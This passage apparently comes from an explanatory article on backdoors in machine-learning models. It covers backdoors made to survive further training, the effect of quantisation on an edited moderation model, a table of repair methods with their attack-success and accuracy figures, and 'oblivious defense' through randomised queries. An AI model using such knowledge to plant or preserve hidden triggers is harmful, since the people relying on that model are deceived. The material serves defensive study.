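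An attacker can also prepare a model to resist further training. In the 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any neural network so that it still gives the same answers but its weights don't change under gradient descent, the standard training method. They also show that the signature backdoor can persist in this way. An owner would probably notice, though, if the whole network stopped learning.

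Quantisation is no more dependable, because a buyer cannot know in advance how it will affect the backdoor or the model. Dabholkar and colleagues rounded their edited models to 4 and 8 bits and concluded that this either leaves the backdoor intact or ruins the model. Their figures mostly support this, with exceptions. In one version of the moderation model QwenGuard, rounding to 4 bits reduced the attack success rate from 100 percent to zero, while 98 percent of the clean answers still matched those of the unedited model at the same precision.

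Methods designed to remove backdoors tend to make a model safer but less accurate. Arazzi and Nocera compared five of them on models whose target class they had identified correctly.

| Repair method | Attack success rate afterwards | Clean accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| I-BAU | 8.3% | 54.6% |
| NAD | 12.7% | 64.5% |
| LoRAcle | 19.9% | 78.2% |
| ANP | 32.2% | 76.9% |
| Fine-Pruning | 32.6% | 72.6% |

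I-BAU and NAD could run on only two of the four network types, so the averages don't all cover the same models. For at least three methods, including LoRAcle, the researchers kept the version with the lowest attack success rate among those that lost no more than five points of accuracy. A buyer doesn't have the real trigger needed to measure that rate and should expect worse results.

LoRAcle also requires the user to know which class to repair. When Arazzi and Nocera applied it to all ten classes of a ResNet-18 with the Narcissus backdoor, it removed the backdoor but lowered accuracy by 22 points. On VGG-19, accuracy fell by 13 points and the trigger still worked every time. Repairing a clean model can also lower its accuracy, by an average of 20 to 31 points with I-BAU and NAD. Reese and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to remove a backdoor completely without damaging the model.

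In theory, a treatment can be harmless to clean models and still come with a proof that it works. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. Their approach builds on an older method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program P adds and subtracts whole numbers, wrapping around at some limit n, but gives wrong answers on a random 15 percent of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and computes

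(x + u) + (y − u),

using P for each of the three operations. Each operation now has a random-looking input and fails about 15 percent of the time, so the whole calculation fails at most about 45 percent of the time. Repeating it with new values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. The user never needs to know which inputs P gets wrong.

The same idea works on the spam filter if its owner can see the scores. The shop's newsletter has five links and two phrases, so it should score 23, the sum of the scores for an email with three links and one phrase (13) and an email with two links and one phrase (10). If an attacker has planted a false score for the newsletter alone, the owner can get the right score by running the other two emails through the filter and adding their scores. The actual method chooses these substitute inputs at random, so that the attacker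 can't prepare for them, and makes each one look like an ordinary input.

The new method queries the model on inputs spread across the ordinary data, where a model with good overall accuracy must usually be right. Randomised smoothing instead adds noise to a single input. The noisy copies all lie close to the original, so an attacker who knows which input matters can corrupt the model's answers in that whole neighbourhood.

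The buyer doesn't need access to the weights, and the guarantee holds however the attacker built the backdoor. But it depends on the structure of the task. The 2024 proofs cover tasks whose correct answers lie close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain functions of yes-or-no inputs, such as shallow decision trees. In the spam example, the method works because scores add up in a known way. Recognising objects in photographs has no comparably simple rule for working out one image's label from the labels of others.
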